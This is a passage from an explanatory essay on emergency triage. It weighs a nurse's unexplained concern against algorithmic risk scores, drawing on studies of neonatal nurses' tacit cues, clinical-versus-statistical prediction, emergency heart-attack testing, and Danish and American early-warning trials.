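Some doctors in the Dutch groups disagreed, regarding gut feelings as a trap and pointing out that nobody had shown their value. Interviews can't settle that dispute, because people remember the hunches that came true, but they can reveal whether a particular hunch had any basis.

### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

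In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit how they could pick out infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the nurses at first couldn't say. The plan listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, was to interview highly proficient nurses, summarise how they made decisions, and have both experienced and novice nurses evaluate the summary.

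The researchers used the critical decision method, an interview built around one real case. If an interviewer asks a nurse how she spots infection, she may recite a textbook or say that she just knows. It is easier for her to talk about a particular baby. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes the procedure in a later study of 19 neonatal nurses. Her subject was necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it. Each interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours:

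1. The nurse recalled a case in which she had suspected the disease and had been right.
2. She and the interviewer drew up a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer went back through the timeline and asked what she had noticed, thought and suspected at each point.
4. The nurse then described a case in which her hunch had been wrong, and one in which she had missed the disease or blamed something else.

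Militello marked the 117 points at which a nurse's view of the baby had changed and counted the cues the nurse mentioned at each.

With this method, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter drew out cues and patterns that the nurses had used without naming. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a clinician relying on experience with adults could have found them reassuring. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for new neonatal nurses.

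These nurses had reasons for their worry, even though they couldn't state them. A doctor who dismissed the worry because they couldn't defend it would have wrongly inferred that they had none. Reading more would not have helped the doctor much, because some of the signs had not been published.

The study gives only limited support for a general rule. It began with nurses who were already good at the task, so it can't show that nurses in general have sound reasons for their worry. Remembered cases also don't show how often the nurses were right, and a nurse who knows that a baby was infected may recall signs she barely noticed at the time. Kahneman and Klein accept that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, and they use these interviews to infer what guided a judgment. The unpublished cues are harder to dismiss, because the nurses can't have copied them from a textbook. However,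 the nurses could have learned them from one another, and nurses at two hospitals can share a mistaken belief. A firmer test would record each cue in advance and count how many infants with and without it became infected.

Militello's study also shows that much of an impression can be put into words, given enough time, because she was able to write down a rough rule. One or two early signs, such as a swelling abdomen or hidden blood in the stool, make an experienced nurse suspicious. Two or more of them together with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, usually make her call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, needs immediate attention. Nearly every sign has an innocent explanation on its own, which may be why a nurse has trouble answering when asked for a single reason.

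The interviews broke much of the nurses' judgment into parts, but one entry on Militello's list is just "look of the baby". She was also surprised to find few differences between the highly experienced nurses and those with one to three years in neonatal care. That does not fit easily with Benner's stages, although the less experienced group had only five nurses, all with at least two years in nursing.

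### From tacit knowledge to a rule

Applied to triage, the case for letting concern prevail has four premises:

1. The tool sees only the record.
2. Some signs of danger never enter the record.
3. A clinician can respond to such signs without being able to name them.
4. A missed emergency costs much more than a false alarm.

Therefore a clinician's unexplained concern should be enough to raise a patient's priority, whatever the score.

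The first premise is true by definition, and the man's grey face is an example of the second. Whether clinicians could record more of these signs is a separate question. The neonatal study supports the third premise. The fourth is hard to deny in an extreme case. If the man has a leaking artery in his abdomen, an hour in the waiting room could kill him, whereas if he has food poisoning, moving him up the queue makes somebody else wait longer.

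Even so, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a missed emergency is R times as bad as a false alarm. Moving the man up is then worthwhile if

R × (chance that he is critically ill) > (chance that he is not)

The tool put his chance of needing critical care at 1%. If we treat that as his chance of being critically ill, R must be more than 99 to justify moving him from level 3 to level 2. Under the earlier invented figures, the nurse's concern raises his chance to about 4.3%, so R only has to be more than 22.5. A department that considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore move him to level 2 only because of her concern.

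If her concern carried no information, R would still have to be more than 99, and the serious harm of a missed emergency would be a reason to move up either everyone with his score or no one. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that her concern adds information to what the record shows. But she doesn't have to be right very often. At 4.3%, the department would be right to listen to her even though she would be wrong about roughly 96 of every 100 such patients.

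The harm done by a false alarm also depends on how many there are. One extra level 2 patient on a quiet evening hardly matters, but the tenth on a crowded evening may delay treatment for someone having a stroke. A rule that always gives way to concern could increase the number of false alarms, because staff who wanted a patient seen quickly for any reason would only have to say they were worried. Stated concern would then be less informative than it is now. The rule is also unfair to patients whose illness nurses tend to overlook, because it helps only those who make nurses worry.

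Some critics object to the lack of a reason in itself. *Navigating complexity of child abuse through intuition and evidence-based guidelines* cites Pellegrino, who held that clinicians have a moral and intellectual duty to examine their intuitions, and Lamond and Thompson, who argued that patients have a right to know how a diagnosis was made. Someone who favours the nurse can reply that moving a patient up the queue is only a way to bring forward the examination that may supply the reasons, and that having to find them first may lose the time she was trying to save. This reply is more convincing for the man with the stomach ache than for the patient who now waits behind him, who may also want an explanation.

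Demanding reasons can also stop nurses from speaking up. Archer, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, reviewed 24 studies of how hospital nurses recognise and respond to patients who are getting worse. Fear of a reprimand was one of their six main themes, and they found it especially among new nurses. In an Australian study, a nurse said that colleagues expected to be told off for wasting the emergency team's time, even though the cards they carried listed worry alone as a reason to call. Most of this evidence comes from wards, where nurses have hours to get to know a patient. But a junior nurse at the triage desk could easily feel the same reluctance when a screen shows level 3 and a list of reasons for it.

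### Whether triage teaches good intuition

The fifth premise depends on whether triage nurses have had a chance to develop the kind of skill the neonatal nurses had. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out the conditions for developing it. Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein spent much of his studying experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed.

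Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory. This works only if cues in that environment reliably go with certain outcomes, and if the person has learned those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Confidence can't replace either condition, so a colleague deciding how seriously to take the nurse's worry should ask what the nurse has had the opportunity to learn, and pay less attention to how sure she sounds.

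Neonatal intensive care does well on both counts. The nurses look after similar patients with a limited set of diseases, watch each baby for hours, and learn from blood tests whether their concerns were justified.

Triage partly meets the condition of regularity. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, and severe blood loss tends to make people pale and clammy whoever they are. But a triage nurse sees every kind of patient and has only a few minutes with each. Kahneman and Klein also note that nurses are expert at some tasks and not at others, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. The same nurse might be excellent at recognizing shock and poor at recognizing a slow bleed inside the skull, and her worry might feel just as strong in both cases.

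Feedback is the weaker point. A triage nurse hands the patient on and often never learns what happened to him. The outcomes she does hear about are a poor sample. If a patient collapses in the waiting room, everyone knows by the end of the shift, but nobody tells her when a man she moved up the queue is sent home with indigestion tablets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician moves 100 patients up the queue in a year because of unexplained concern, and 10 of them are seriously ill. Colleagues tell her about 8 of those 10, because they were good catches, but about only 9 of the other 90. From what she hears, she was right 8 times out of 17, or nearly half the time, when her true rate is one in ten. She also learns nothing from patients who never worried her, went home, and fell ill somewhere else.

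Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from feedback. His main example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Triage has a milder version of this problem, because an urgent label can itself affect what happens to a patient. If the nurse hears that a man she moved up the queue was admitted, she will count it as a success, although her decision may have helped cause the admission.

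Fifteen years of triage experience is weak evidence of good intuition in a department that tells its nurses little about what happens to their patients. Defenders of the view can reply that the hospital could provide this feedback. It usually knows who went to intensive care and who went home, so it could regularly send each nurse a list of every patient she moved up on unexplained concern, with the outcome, along with the patients she left at level 3 who later needed critical care. The list would include the dull cases that nobody discusses and she doesn't remember. It would work best if it gave the final diagnosis as well as whether the patient was admitted, since her own triage label partly influences admission.

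Hospitals can also provide practice. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, applied the method from the neonatal studies to the early recognition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They did so because cuts in training hours had left new doctors with fewer chances to manage critically ill patients. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) describes a similar project for nursing students. In a simulation, learners can find out within minutes whether they were right. But a simulated patient shows only the signs its designers knew about, so nurses can't use it to discover signs nobody has named yet. They would have to learn such signs from real patients, and dangerously ill patients with normal records are rare enough that one nurse might need years to see many.

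## The view that clinicians should rarely depart from the score

A tool's developers can draw on hundreds of thousands of past visits, far more than one nurse will ever see. Some people conclude from this that a department should almost always follow the score. They would leave the man with the stomach ache at level 3 unless the nurse could name something about him that the tool had not taken into account. They accept that some hunches are right, but doubt that anyone can identify those reliably enough for acting on hunches to do more good than harm.

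### The broken leg

The argument goes back to the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in most of them the experts predicted no more accurately than the formula.

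Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are so rare, so the observer should predict that he will stay at home.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula because anyone can check it and it nearly settles the question by itself. An observer goes wrong by giving the same weight to the man's tired face or bad mood. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, quotes a 1989 paper by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl on experts who can overrule a formula freely: "clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

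This can happen even to an expert who finds real exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right. An expert overrules it 50 times and is right 30 times. Each good override corrects an error and each bad one adds an error, so the total rises to 810. Encouraged, she overrules the formula on 300 of the next 1,000 predictions, of which it would again have got 800 right. She is right 100 times, more than three times as often as before, but the total falls to 700 because her other 200 overrides replace correct predictions with wrong ones.

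Someone who favours the score can therefore accept the man's grey face as a reason for level 2, because a colleague can check it. A worry without a stated reason could come from something the score missed, as in the broken-leg example, or just from the clinician's bad mood.

### Half a century of comparisons

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled decades of studies comparing experts with formulas in predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl wrote that there were 136 studies and that no more than 5% favoured the expert. On those figures, 45 to 64 studies clearly favoured the formula and about seven at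 most favoured the expert. In the remaining half or more, the two performed about equally well.

A later review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Studies have repeatedly found this modest advantage.

One likely reason is that people are better at collecting information than at combining it. A nurse may notice the man's age, pain and vomiting but weigh them differently at the end of a shift than at the start, or because last week's patient with a stomach ache nearly died. A formula gives each fact the same weight every time. It may also be cheaper to use, so equal accuracy is often enough reason to prefer it.

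But these reviews mostly compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone. If a triage nurse sees the tool's recommendation and occasionally overrides it, her overall accuracy without the tool doesn't establish how often those overrides are right.

### Heart attacks and the patients nobody tested

The most detailed evidence from emergency departments concerns doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a slight squeezing in the chest. To know for certain whether an artery is blocked, a cardiologist has to pass an instrument into the arteries of the heart and inject dye, a procedure that can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke. Some patients first have a stress test, in which doctors make the heart work harder and watch for signs of poor blood supply. Doctors can't reasonably test everyone with nausea.

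In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits. About 15% of the tested patients then received a stent (a metal tube that holds the artery open) or open-heart surgery, which they treated as a sign that the test had found a blockage.

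The researchers trained a model on three quarters of the patients to predict which tests would find one, and checked it on the rest. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit, including diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the previous two years and the main symptom recorded at triage. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cut-offs to all patients, tested or not.

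| Predicted risk | Tests that found a blockage | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all such patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

Doctors tested many patients who were unlikely to benefit. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for good value. Doctors had met the patients in the lowest-risk group and chosen to test them, but only about one test in 90 found a blockage. If the doctors had noticed private signs of danger in these patients, those signs rarely indicated a blockage. The comparison with triage is loose, because many of these patients probably had an ordinary reason for a test, such as chest pain, and moving someone up a queue costs far less than an invasive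 procedure.

Doctors also left more than 60% of the highest-risk patients untested. They may have missed the danger or seen something reassuring. Mullainathan and Obermeyer took the second possibility seriously because the model's predictions for untested patients were not believable. Tests had found 266 blockages in the quarter of patients set aside to check the model. Taken at face value, the predictions implied another 2,738 among the untested high-risk patients.

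Doctors had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for many patients, but the model did not. When the researchers added the ECGs to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients among them. A hospital that had followed the original model would have tested far too many people.

The researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Among all untested patients eligible for the analysis, 1.1% had one of these events, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. In the two highest of ten risk groups, which made up less than 1% of the untested, the rate was 8.3%, well above that threshold.

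Frailty probably does not explain why doctors left these high-risk patients untested. They averaged 58.5 years old, almost the same as the tested patients, while patients with known reasons to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. Many had not even had an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors normally order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so their doctors probably had not recognised the danger. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 4.3% of untested patients without an ECG had an event, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients. The lower figure suggests that doctors did have information the model lacked, but it was still more than twice the guideline threshold.

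### How changes of shift help to separate knowledge from error

Testing some high-risk patients at random would show most clearly whether doctors were wrong to withhold tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the triage rota as an imperfect substitute. One nurse might notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor, while another might attribute the sweating to hot weather. Patients with similar records therefore had different chances of being tested, depending on which nurse was on duty when they arrived.

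If doctors withhold tests for good private reasons, the extra tests on a high-testing shift should go to patients who don't need them and should not improve their health. If doctors withhold tests by mistake, some of the extra tests should catch blockages, and more patients should survive. Patients don't choose the shift, so unrecorded facts about them should be about equally common on high-testing and low-testing shifts. The study could check this only for recorded facts, such as age, sex, race and income, and found no important differences.

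Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health across all patients. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, however, it was associated with a death rate over the following year that was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third. Withholding tests seems to have been a mistake, at least for these patients.

A shift that orders more tests may also be more attentive in other ways. The researchers reply that better care in general should also have helped lower-risk patients, but those patients did not benefit. That answers much of the worry, although an attentive team might mostly help people with failing hearts. The comparison also can't cover patients whom no shift would have tested, and there may have been good reasons not to test some of them that are missing from the data.

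The doctors in the study seem to have gone wrong by reasoning too simply. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 pieces of information, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms and too little to old laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, a patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than one without it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had thought that experts' reasoning was too complicated, but either fault would be a reason to rely more on a formula.

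An analysis of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, found the same two kinds of error, though the data were less detailed. More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk somewhat better, so clinicians can apparently learn to do this to some extent. The doctors had no score, so although the study shows that one could have alerted them to patients they overlooked, it doesn't test whether they would have overruled it wisely.

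### Variation between clinicians and bias between patients

Unexplained concern depends a good deal on which clinician is on duty, as well as on the patient. The three senior physicians in Lille disagreed about almost a quarter of patients despite reading the same transcripts, and undertriage varied threefold between the Californian hospitals.

In the heart attack study, testing varied between shifts at the same hospital. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer ranked shifts by how often doctors tested other patients, a high-risk patient on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of a test on the lowest-testing shifts and a 19.9% chance on the highest. When they grouped shifts by an estimate of each shift's own tendency to test, the figures were 5.8% and 32.3%. This part of the study drew its sample differently, so the rates don't match the table. Part of the wider gap is probably chance, because a shift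 when doctors happen to test several patients in a row will tend to land in the high-testing group. Even the narrower gap means that two people with the same risk could get different care because they arrived at different times.

Some of the variation is related to who the patient is. Sax and colleagues found that triage errors in California differed by race, sex and age. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested women and older patients slightly more than their predicted risk justified, and Hispanic patients slightly less. These differences don't prove prejudice, since groups may also differ in their symptoms or in what their records contain. Language could have a similar effect. A nurse may mistake a patient's slow answers for a symptom when he is translating in his head, or attribute them to translation when they are an early sign of a stroke.

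Such a pattern is hard to find when clinicians can override the tool without giving a reason. For example, the tool might put two groups of 1,000 patients at level 3, with 20 seriously ill people in each. Nurses might find it easier to tell when someone in the first group is seriously ill.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients moved up | 8 | 4 |
| Other patients moved up | 40 | 20 |
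| Share of moved-up patients who were ill | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Share of ill patients moved up | 40% | 20% |

A manager who reviews the overrides will find that nurses were right equally often in both groups, and no individual override will look unfair. But nurses are only half as likely to move up an ill patient in the second group. Because the unfairness is in the overrides they didn't make, the hospital has to follow up the patients nobody was worried about to find it.

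Requiring nurses to give a reason would help somewhat. If they often write "pale and sweating" for one group and rarely for another, the hospital can investigate whether they are overlooking pallor on darker skin. But a written reason may not be the real one, so requiring it doesn't rule out prejudice. The hospital can test a tool by giving it the same record twice, changing only the patient's race, and comparing the scores, but it can't run that test on a nurse assessing a patient in person.

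Refusing all unexplained overrides would also treat the two groups equally, but only because the 12 ill patients whom the nurses had found would stay at level 3. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what happened to the people who waited behind the 60 others.

### How far the case reaches

The evidence for formulas supports using a score more strongly than it supports ignoring a worried nurse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that an expert can be less accurate than a model overall and still add information to it. An override rule should depend on how patients fare in the cases where the nurse disagrees with the tool.

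Counting correct predictions also treats every error as equally bad. CogSci Summaries notes that clinical judgment may be preferable where errors have serious consequences, and a missed emergency at triage is an obvious example. Supporters of the score can reasonably reply that a department worried about missed emergencies can lower the tool's threshold for every patient without trusting clinicians' hunches.

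Lowering the threshold, however, also moves up many patients who are not critically ill. Among 1,000 patients with the same 1% risk as the man with the stomach ache, 10 would be critically ill, but a lower threshold would move up all 1,000. Under the earlier invented figures, nurses would be worried about roughly 83 of them, including three or four of the 10. If their worry carried no information, those 83 would include fewer than one critically ill person on average, the same as 83 patients picked at random, and supporters of the score would be right to ignore it. The choice between the two policies depends on which of these figures is nearer the truth.

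The heart attack study also applies unevenly to this man's case. Its most serious finding concerns patients whose records showed danger while their doctors apparently suspected nothing. That is a strong argument for moving patients up when the score is high, but a weaker one for holding a patient back when the score is low and the nurse is worried. A department could consistently do the first without the second. The low-risk patients whose tests found nothing are better evidence against the nurse, but they mainly show that doctors test too much, not that unexplained concern is worthless.

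Following a score does not necessarily remove bias either. Suppose that in each of two groups, 5% of patients with a certain complaint are having heart attacks, but doctors diagnose all of the heart attacks in the first group and only half in the second. A model trained on those diagnoses could learn a risk of 5% for the first group and 2.5% for the second. If the threshold for urgent care is 4%, patients in the second group will wait because doctors missed heart attacks in people like them. Wording in the notes can also mislead a language model, as happened in the tests with stigmatising descriptions. A nurse who spots such a mistake needs a way to correct it.

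Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn against assuming that the algorithm is right whenever it and a doctor disagree. Assuming that doctors have no information that the algorithm lacks rules out the main way they could do better. The researchers suggest combining the algorithm's predictions with what doctors know instead of replacing their judgment.

Meehl's own exception raises a harder problem for a strict rule. A broken leg justifies an override because it greatly changes the odds and the formula leaves it out. Naming the injury lets other people check it, but it would change the odds just as much if the observer could only sense that the man wasn't going anywhere. The neonatal nurses couldn't name some of their signs of infection until researchers drew them out in interviews. Under a rule that accepted only stated reasons, those nurses would have had to wait for the blood tests.

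The formulas in Meehl's tradition sometimes used clinicians' impressions. In one early study of psychiatric patients who had received shock therapy, the equation clearly beat the staff's predictions, but some of the "facts" entered into it were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed every day. A triage tool that uses only vital signs, history and a typed complaint doesn't include these impressions.

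## The view that concern should be recorded and fed into the tool

Some people think a department can use both the nurse's judgment and the tool's score, because she could enter her worry as data for the tool to include in its calculation. With results from thousands of patients, the hospital could then work out how well such worries predict outcomes. People who hold this view disagree about how to record a feeling as data, and researchers have tested some methods much more thoroughly than others.

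### A rating at the desk

The simplest method is to ask the nurse to rate her worry about the patient from 0 to 3 after she enters the vital signs. She doesn't have to give a reason. The developers later compare the ratings with what happened to the patients and calculate a likelihood ratio for each rating. The figures below are invented, and the last column starts from the man's 1% risk.

| Worry | Share of critically ill patients | Share of other patients | Likelihood ratio | His risk becomes |
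|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 45% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| 1 (slight) | 20% | 12% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 2 (moderate) | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| 3 (strong) | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 7.0% |

In the earlier example, level 2 began at 4%, so only a strong worry would move the patient up to it. A moderately worried nurse might still want to override the tool. But the 3.3% already includes her worry, so she and her colleagues would be arguing about whether 3.3% is high enough, no longer about whether her worry should count.

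A rating of 0 also lowers his estimated risk slightly. This only works if nurses rate every patient. If they fill in the field only when something bothers them, a blank could mean that the nurse was not worried or that she was too busy to fill it in.

The ratio still averages worries prompted by a patient's grey face with worries prompted by a nurse's long shift. It also averages across nurses, and the hospital would struggle to calculate a separate ratio for each one. Among 1,000 patients with a 1% risk, a nurse would be strongly worried about only one or two who were critically ill. The hospital would have to start with a shared ratio and adjust it slowly for each nurse.

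### Two Danish trials

The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm builds the nurse's impression into the acuity level. It assigns a level from 1 to 4 based on vital signs, and the nurse can then raise the urgency by up to two levels or lower it by one without having to explain why.

*The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* (Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues, 2019) compared the Copenhagen algorithm with a standard system that looks up the patient's complaint on a chart and uses the complaint or the vital signs, whichever gives the more urgent level. Two large Danish hospitals alternated between the systems in an order decided by a coin toss. The trial covered 45,347 visits in 2015 and early 2016 and excluded patients with minor injuries.

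Within 30 days, 3.42% of patients had died under the Copenhagen system and 3.43% under the standard one. The new system easily passed the researchers' test, which was that its death rate be no more than half a percentage point higher. It put 16.4% of patients in the second most urgent level, compared with 29.0% under the standard system. Critics of unexplained concern might expect the opposite, with nurses who have this much freedom filling the urgent queue with false alarms.

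The Copenhagen system also missed more of the patients who died. If the two most urgent levels count as a flag, it flagged 44% of the patients who died within 30 days and 19% of the others, while the standard system flagged 52% and 31%. However, the likelihood ratios are about 2.3 and 1.7, so a Copenhagen flag was stronger evidence that a patient would die. The Copenhagen system's AUC for death within 30 days was also slightly higher (0.67 against 0.64). For death within two days, which faster treatment on arrival is more likely to prevent, the two systems were practically equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

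The trial can't isolate the value of the nurses' judgment, because the Copenhagen system also dropped the complaint chart. A nurse who raised a patient's level because of chest pain was doing what the chart used to do, and she could have given her reason. The trial does show that two busy departments could let nurses adjust the level without explanation and see no rise in deaths.

The second Danish experiment took place on hospital wards. Nurses in eastern Denmark use the National Early Warning Score, which turns a patient's vital signs into a number from 0 to 20 and sets how soon someone must measure them again. The Individual Early Warning Score lets nurses subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6 based on their own assessment. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2022) reports that a randomised trial of 90,964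 patients found the adjustable score as good as the original on deaths within 30 days. The adjustable score reduced routine measurements only slightly.

However, deaths rose among surgical patients. Nurses may have subtracted points from patients whose scores should have stayed high, which would have delayed their next check. The rise could also be due to chance, since researchers who compare several groups will sometimes find a difference in one. A department worried about missed emergencies could avoid the risk of wrongly lowered scores by letting nurses only add points, just as the Dutch family doctors could use gut feeling only to make a referral.

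Langkjaer and colleagues also spent 180 hours watching 32 nurses use the two scores. Busy nurses sometimes handed the measurements to nursing students or healthcare assistants, and on some wards this was normal practice. A field for clinical concern is much less useful if the person filling it in is there only to take measurements. One emergency nurse told the researchers that she didn't really learn anything from the electronic record and had to go and see the patient. An adjustable score depends on someone with her experience seeing the patient.

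### Asking only for what the tool can't see

A general rating of concern can count the same facts twice, because the tool already has the man's age and vomiting, which may be part of what worries the nurse. In 2021, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking the human only for an adjustment based on information the model does not have.

For example, two patients might each have a record that deserves 3 points of risk. The first patient's nurse sees a grey face worth 2 more points but underrates the record at 2, so her total is 4. The second patient's nurse sees nothing unusual but overrates the record at 4, so her total is also 4. A tool that receives only these totals can't distinguish the patients, although the first is in more danger. If each nurse instead gives only an adjustment for what she saw, the tool adds 2 and 0 to its own 3 points and gets 5 for the first patient and 3 for the second.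 The nurses' mistakes in weighing the record then don't affect the scores.

A nurse has to know what information the tool has already used to answer the narrower question, so the screen would need to list it. The screen should probably hide the recommended level until she has answered, because a nurse who has just read "level 3" may dismiss her worry.

But a nurse with an unexplained concern can't subtract the part that comes from the man's age, because she doesn't know what prompted the feeling. A general rating may be the only honest answer she can give. The developers can then remove some of the double counting by comparing patients with the same score and checking whether those who worried a nurse had worse outcomes. This corrects the average weight of a rating, but it doesn't separate the two patients in the example, whose nurses would both still report a 4.

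### Breaking the first impression into parts

Another method is to replace the impression with a checklist that anyone could fill in. Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations*, tried this at a university hospital in Linz, Austria. One final-year medical student watched 1,506 adults from when they entered the triage room until the nurse began to take their history. The student recorded 18 observations, including how each patient walked, sat and breathed, the colour of their face, the state of their clothes, and whether they had brought a suitcase.

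This form would finally have a field for the grey face of the man with the stomach ache. But the student recorded a pale face in 223 patients and a greyish one in only seven, which is too few for any model to learn much about greyness.

The researchers trained models on the observations and basic facts such as age. The AUC was 0.73 for identifying patients in the two most urgent Manchester categories and 0.80 for predicting admission. Only ten patients died, and the model for death flagged nobody. Age was the strongest predictor of urgency and admission, followed by whether the patient could walk. Other strong predictors were arriving by ambulance, lying on a stretcher, breathing abnormally and bringing a suitcase.

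The study supports the method less than it appears to, because its measure of urgency was the category assigned by the triage nurse, who could also see the patient walk in or arrive on a stretcher. The model was therefore partly predicting her reaction to the observations the student had ticked. The most dangerous cases went straight to the resuscitation room and never entered the study. Age and arrival by ambulance are usually in the record already, and the study didn't test whether adding the other observations would improve a tool that already has the vital signs and the complaint.

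The suitcase probably means that the patient, a relative or a doctor already expected a hospital stay, so a model that uses it relies on that person's judgment. The man with the stomach ache walked in unaided, so the strongest observation after age would make him seem less ill, however bad his colour was.

Still, the student had only six weeks' experience in the department, which suggests that collecting such details doesn't take an expert. Tschoellitsch and colleagues think they underestimated the value of a first impression, since it surely contains more than 18 things. They can't say how well two observers would agree, because they had only one. A nurse with two minutes per patient couldn't complete the whole form, but she could easily tick a box for "unable to walk".

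A camera could collect some of these details without using her time. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes FORSEE, a Dutch project developing a camera to detect early signs of deterioration and testing it on a ward where most patients are recovering from open-heart surgery. A ward camera can compare a patient with how he looked an hour ago. At the triage desk, the system would have to assess a stranger's face within minutes, in whatever light the room has, and it could miss pallor on dark skin if it had learned mainly from pale faces. It would also be limited to what shows on video. The neonatal nurses' "look of the baby" might be visible to a camera, but a model could learn it only from many examples, and someone would have to label which babies had the look.

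### Reading concern from what nurses do

All these methods except the camera add to the nurse's work. The most thoroughly tested system of this kind adds no work, because it infers concern from records that nurses already make.

With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records have no equally visible signal, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses type into them. But a worried nurse also behaves differently. If her ward requires vital signs every four hours and she takes them every hour, and adds a comment at three in the morning, the pattern suggests concern even if every reading is normal.

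CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is a model that looks for such patterns. Its developers trained it on 217,166 hospital stays. It uses the previous 24 hours of nursing records to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It adjusts for other factors that affect how much nurses write, such as the time of day and the day of the week. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which the whole care team can see.

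Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They randomly chose half the units to show the icon and left the other half unchanged. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022.

After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death at any given point in the stay was about 36% lower in the units with the icon. Patients in those units went home after an average of 158 hours instead of 173, and slightly fewer developed sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff acting earlier. Cardiac arrests and readmissions didn't differ clearly. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research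 for doctors, gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

That is a very large effect for software that only displays a coloured icon, so it matters how the researchers counted deaths. They included a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. Someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Since the icon increased transfers, some deaths could have been left out of the count. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. Transfers rose by about 0.18 percentage points and deaths fell by 0.40, so even if every extra transferred patient had died, more than half of the difference would remain. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, which probably blurred the comparison. The people who built the system ran the trial, and it took place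 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

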